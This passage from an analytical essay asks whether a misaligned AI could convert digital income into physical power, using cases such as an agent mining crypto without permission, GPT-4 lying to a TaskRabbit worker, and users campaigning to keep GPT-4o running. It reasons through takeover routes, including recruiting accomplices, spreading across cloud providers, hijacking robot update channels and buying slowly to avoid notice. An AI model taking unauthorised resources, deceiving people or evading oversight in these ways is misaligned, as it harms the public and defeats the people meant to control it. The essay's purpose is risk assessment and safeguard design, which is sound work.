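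ROME is closer to the pessimists' story than Truth Terminal is, because the agent took a resource without permission, but it is weak evidence that the agent wanted money. An agent trained to try many actions on a computer will sometimes try a common one for no good reason, and mining with spare computing power is common. Nothing in the report suggests that the agent planned how to spend the proceeds. The case probably belongs near the ambiguous end of the likelihood ratios used earlier for sandbox escapes.

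It is technically easy for an AI to hire people. In early 2023, testers at the organisation now called METR had GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers helped it at several points. Since February 2026, people have been able to list their skills and hourly rates on a website called RentAHuman for AI agents to book them. Many people signed up, but a *Wired* reporter who did so found little real work, and much of that was publicity for AI companies. There are far more people willing to work for an AI agent than agents with money and a reason to hire them.

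Agents may soon have more money, because they are quickly getting better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and data analysis, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

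The original clients paid an average of about $630 per project. If clients paid only for acceptable results, an agent that succeeded on 41.3% of projects would earn about $260 per attempt. This estimate is probably too high, since agents presumably fail more often on longer, better-paid projects, and a freelancer who disappoints most clients soon stops getting work. Computing costs would also reduce the agent's profit. But the trend is important because honest income is the hardest kind to object to.

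Followers can help an AI system without giving it money. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many describing the older model as a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could still have been several hundred thousand people. Users campaigned and signed petitions again, but OpenAI retired the model on February 13.

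The campaign kept GPT-4o available in the app for about six months longer than OpenAI had planned. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o was trying to bring this about. It had learned to please people, and the people it pleased defended it. A system could therefore gain some protection from being switched off without seeking it, which makes the behaviour hard to test for. The users wanted to go on talking to GPT-4o, but nothing suggests that they would have gone as far as renting a warehouse for it. The British experiments showed that persuasive chatbots can add a lot of signatures to a petition, but nobody has measured how many people would do something expensive or illegal for a chatbot.

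### What the money would buy

Published totals allow a rough estimate of how much physical capability digital income could buy:

number bought = income × share that survives seizure ÷ price

According to The Korea Times, governments and companies have frozen more than $2.7 billion of the $6.3 billion taken in the Binance theft, leaving at most $3.6 billion, or 57%. The price of labour used here is the average earnings of North Korea's overseas IT workers, which the monitoring team's report puts at $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. The price of a robot is the range Rivière and Denain list for humanoids, $13,500 to $130,000.

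The other rows in the table apply the same calculation to a misaligned system and to legitimate companies. No AI system is known to have supported itself through crime, so the table supposes that one captures 1% of the $893 million in AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, and loses the same share to seizure. For companies, which face no such seizures, the table uses investment rather than revenue, counting the nearly $12 billion that investors have put into humanoid robot start-ups in 2026.

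| Source of money | Amount | Share kept | Skilled workers for a year | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft (a state) | $6.3 billion | 57% | 30,000 | 28,000 to 267,000 |
| 1% of reported AI-related losses (a misaligned system) | $8.9 million | 57% | 42 | 39 to 377 |
| Investment in humanoid start-ups (companies) | $12 billion | 100% | 100,000 | 92,000 to 889,000 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the buyer can spend every unfrozen dollar, that laundering costs nothing, that large orders don't raise prices, and that the robots need no repairs, operators or electricity. The share of stolen money that thieves keep is especially uncertain. North Korea cashed out all of the Bybit money, so its share would be near 100% before fees. If investigators had frozen 90% of the Binance money instead of 43%, the thieves could have hired about 5,000 workers for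 a year instead of 30,000.

The supply of robots is a tighter limit than money. Manufacturers worldwide shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, and even by the low estimate, the money from the Binance theft would buy nearly three quarters of that number. Most of these robots couldn't do much for their owner anyway, because robots still handle unfamiliar objects badly, so for now a rational buyer would hire people instead.

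The row for a misaligned system is therefore the most worrying of the three, although its numbers are by far the smallest. Forty-two skilled people working for a year couldn't run a power grid or replace the AI's worn-out chips, but they might be enough to carry out a biological attack. The lag in robotics does little to prevent such an attack, and a modest income would remove another obstacle to it.

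### Identity, seizure and suppliers

An AI system trying to buy physical capability would first have to pass as a person, because banks, employers and landlords check identities and it has none. North Korea's IT workers, who also reach their employers only through a screen, have roughly the same problem because no American company would knowingly hire them. They paid people in the United States to help. The US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes two helpers whose scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million.

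Identity checks didn't stop that scheme, but they forced it to rely on accomplices whom police could arrest. In one coordinated effort, investigators searched 29 sites in 16 states that were known or suspected "laptop farms", where helpers keep the computers that make foreign workers appear to be in America (US Justice Department). An AI system that used the same method would have the same weakness. It might recruit more carefully, but its accomplices could still confess, and a deal from prosecutors would give them a reason to.

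Asset seizure has become faster, though unevenly. Stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins, and they and others stopped nearly $2.7 billion soon after the Binance theft. When TRM Labs published its count, the attackers still held another $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. In October 2025, American prosecutors sought the forfeiture of about $15 billion in bitcoin, more than North Korea has stolen in ten years. The bitcoin was linked to the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, whom the prosecutors accused of running scam compounds.

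Smaller recoveries are more typical, and courts can be slow to approve them. *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue* covers US forfeiture actions worth just over $15 million, about 0.5% of what North Korea stole in the period the monitoring team studied. In another case, involving $7.74 million linked to North Korean workers, a judge approved forfeiture of only part of the money because prosecutors had not adequately identified most of the cryptocurrency addresses (Financial News (2026)).

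Suppliers can do more damage to a buyer than a court can, because they can stop service at once. In June 2026 American investigators seized a cloud computing account that hosted systems for subsidiaries of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose services North Korea's hackers had used (IRS, *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group*, 2026). In November the Treasury moved to cut off a Seychelles-based exchange from the American financial system over at least $16.7 billion in transactions linked to illicit activity (Reddy, *US blacklists Seychelles-based crypto exchange over North Korean laundering*, 2026).

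An AI system depends on suppliers even more than a gang does, because a misaligned system stops running if it loses all its computing power, while a gang that loses its cloud account can open another. The system could reduce this risk by running copies with several providers, but that would give more people a chance to notice an unexplained customer.

### Owning machines and commanding them

No country lets software own property, so a person or company has to hold the title to anything an AI system buys, as Ayrey held Truth Terminal's wallet. That owner can change their mind, go bankrupt or keep the money, and the AI system can't easily sue if it is cheated.

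A robot won't reconsider its orders, but whoever can update or disable its software has more power over it than whoever paid for it. A manufacturer could remotely shut down a fleet of stolen or suspicious robots. This control also supports the pessimists' case, because an AI system that got into the manufacturer's computers could command robots that other people had bought, without needing to earn any money. RAND's warning about software updates describes this route, which requires hacking, and AI systems are much more advanced at hacking than at business.

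A company growing on AI revenue faces almost none of these obstacles. It has an identity, its bank wants its business, and suppliers compete to sell to it. Its employees work there openly and expect to take instructions. The remaining safeguard is that people in the company decide what to buy and how to use it. That safeguard could weaken without anyone breaking the law if managers found that an AI system usually made better purchasing decisions than they did and stopped checking them. In that case, the allies Karnofsky describes would also be the satisfied owners Christiano describes.

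I think this version of the conversion argument deserves the most attention, although the evidence for it is mostly about incentives. The criminal version has better evidence, but it depends on a human organisation that could usually have done great harm without much help from AI.

### Whether the spending would be a warning

Optimists can reply that buying physical capability would itself be a warning shot, because a large secret buyer would eventually have to appear in the market. If an unknown customer ordered three quarters of the world's humanoid robots, manufacturers, journalists and intelligence agencies would all want to know why.

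This reply works well for large purchases of unusual things but badly for small ones. Thousands of businesses have 42 skilled employees, and a few hundred robots would be an ordinary order in a year when investors are putting billions into the industry. Such an order is about as likely to come from an honest start-up as from a front for an AI system, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It will become even weaker evidence as robots become common. A buyer willing to wait could make the same purchases in 2030 with much less risk of being questioned.

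Recognising the buyer may not be enough either. North Korea's thefts are among the most closely watched cases of digital crime funding physical power. Investigators can trace stolen cryptocurrency on public ledgers, and eleven governments have published what they believe it pays for. North Korea still stole several times as much in 2026 as in any earlier year. On the day the FBI named it as the Binance thief, President Trump told Fox Business that if North Korea was responsible, "we'll talk to them about it". The claim about evidence held up in this case, but the claim about response largely failed, partly because North Korea already had nuclear weapons.

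The freezes came quickly and recovered a large share of the money from the Binance theft before the thieves could spend it. This suggests that governments and companies are better at blocking a payment than at punishing the buyer afterward. The same approach might work against an AI system. Banks could require a named person to be responsible for any account an AI agent uses, and sellers of robots or laboratory equipment could ask who will control the equipment in a large order, as well as who is paying for it.

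Those checks would do little about a growing company, since its purchases are public and its answers would all be true. An auditor would need different evidence, such as how often managers reject purchases their AI system proposes and whether they could run the warehouse for a week without the system.
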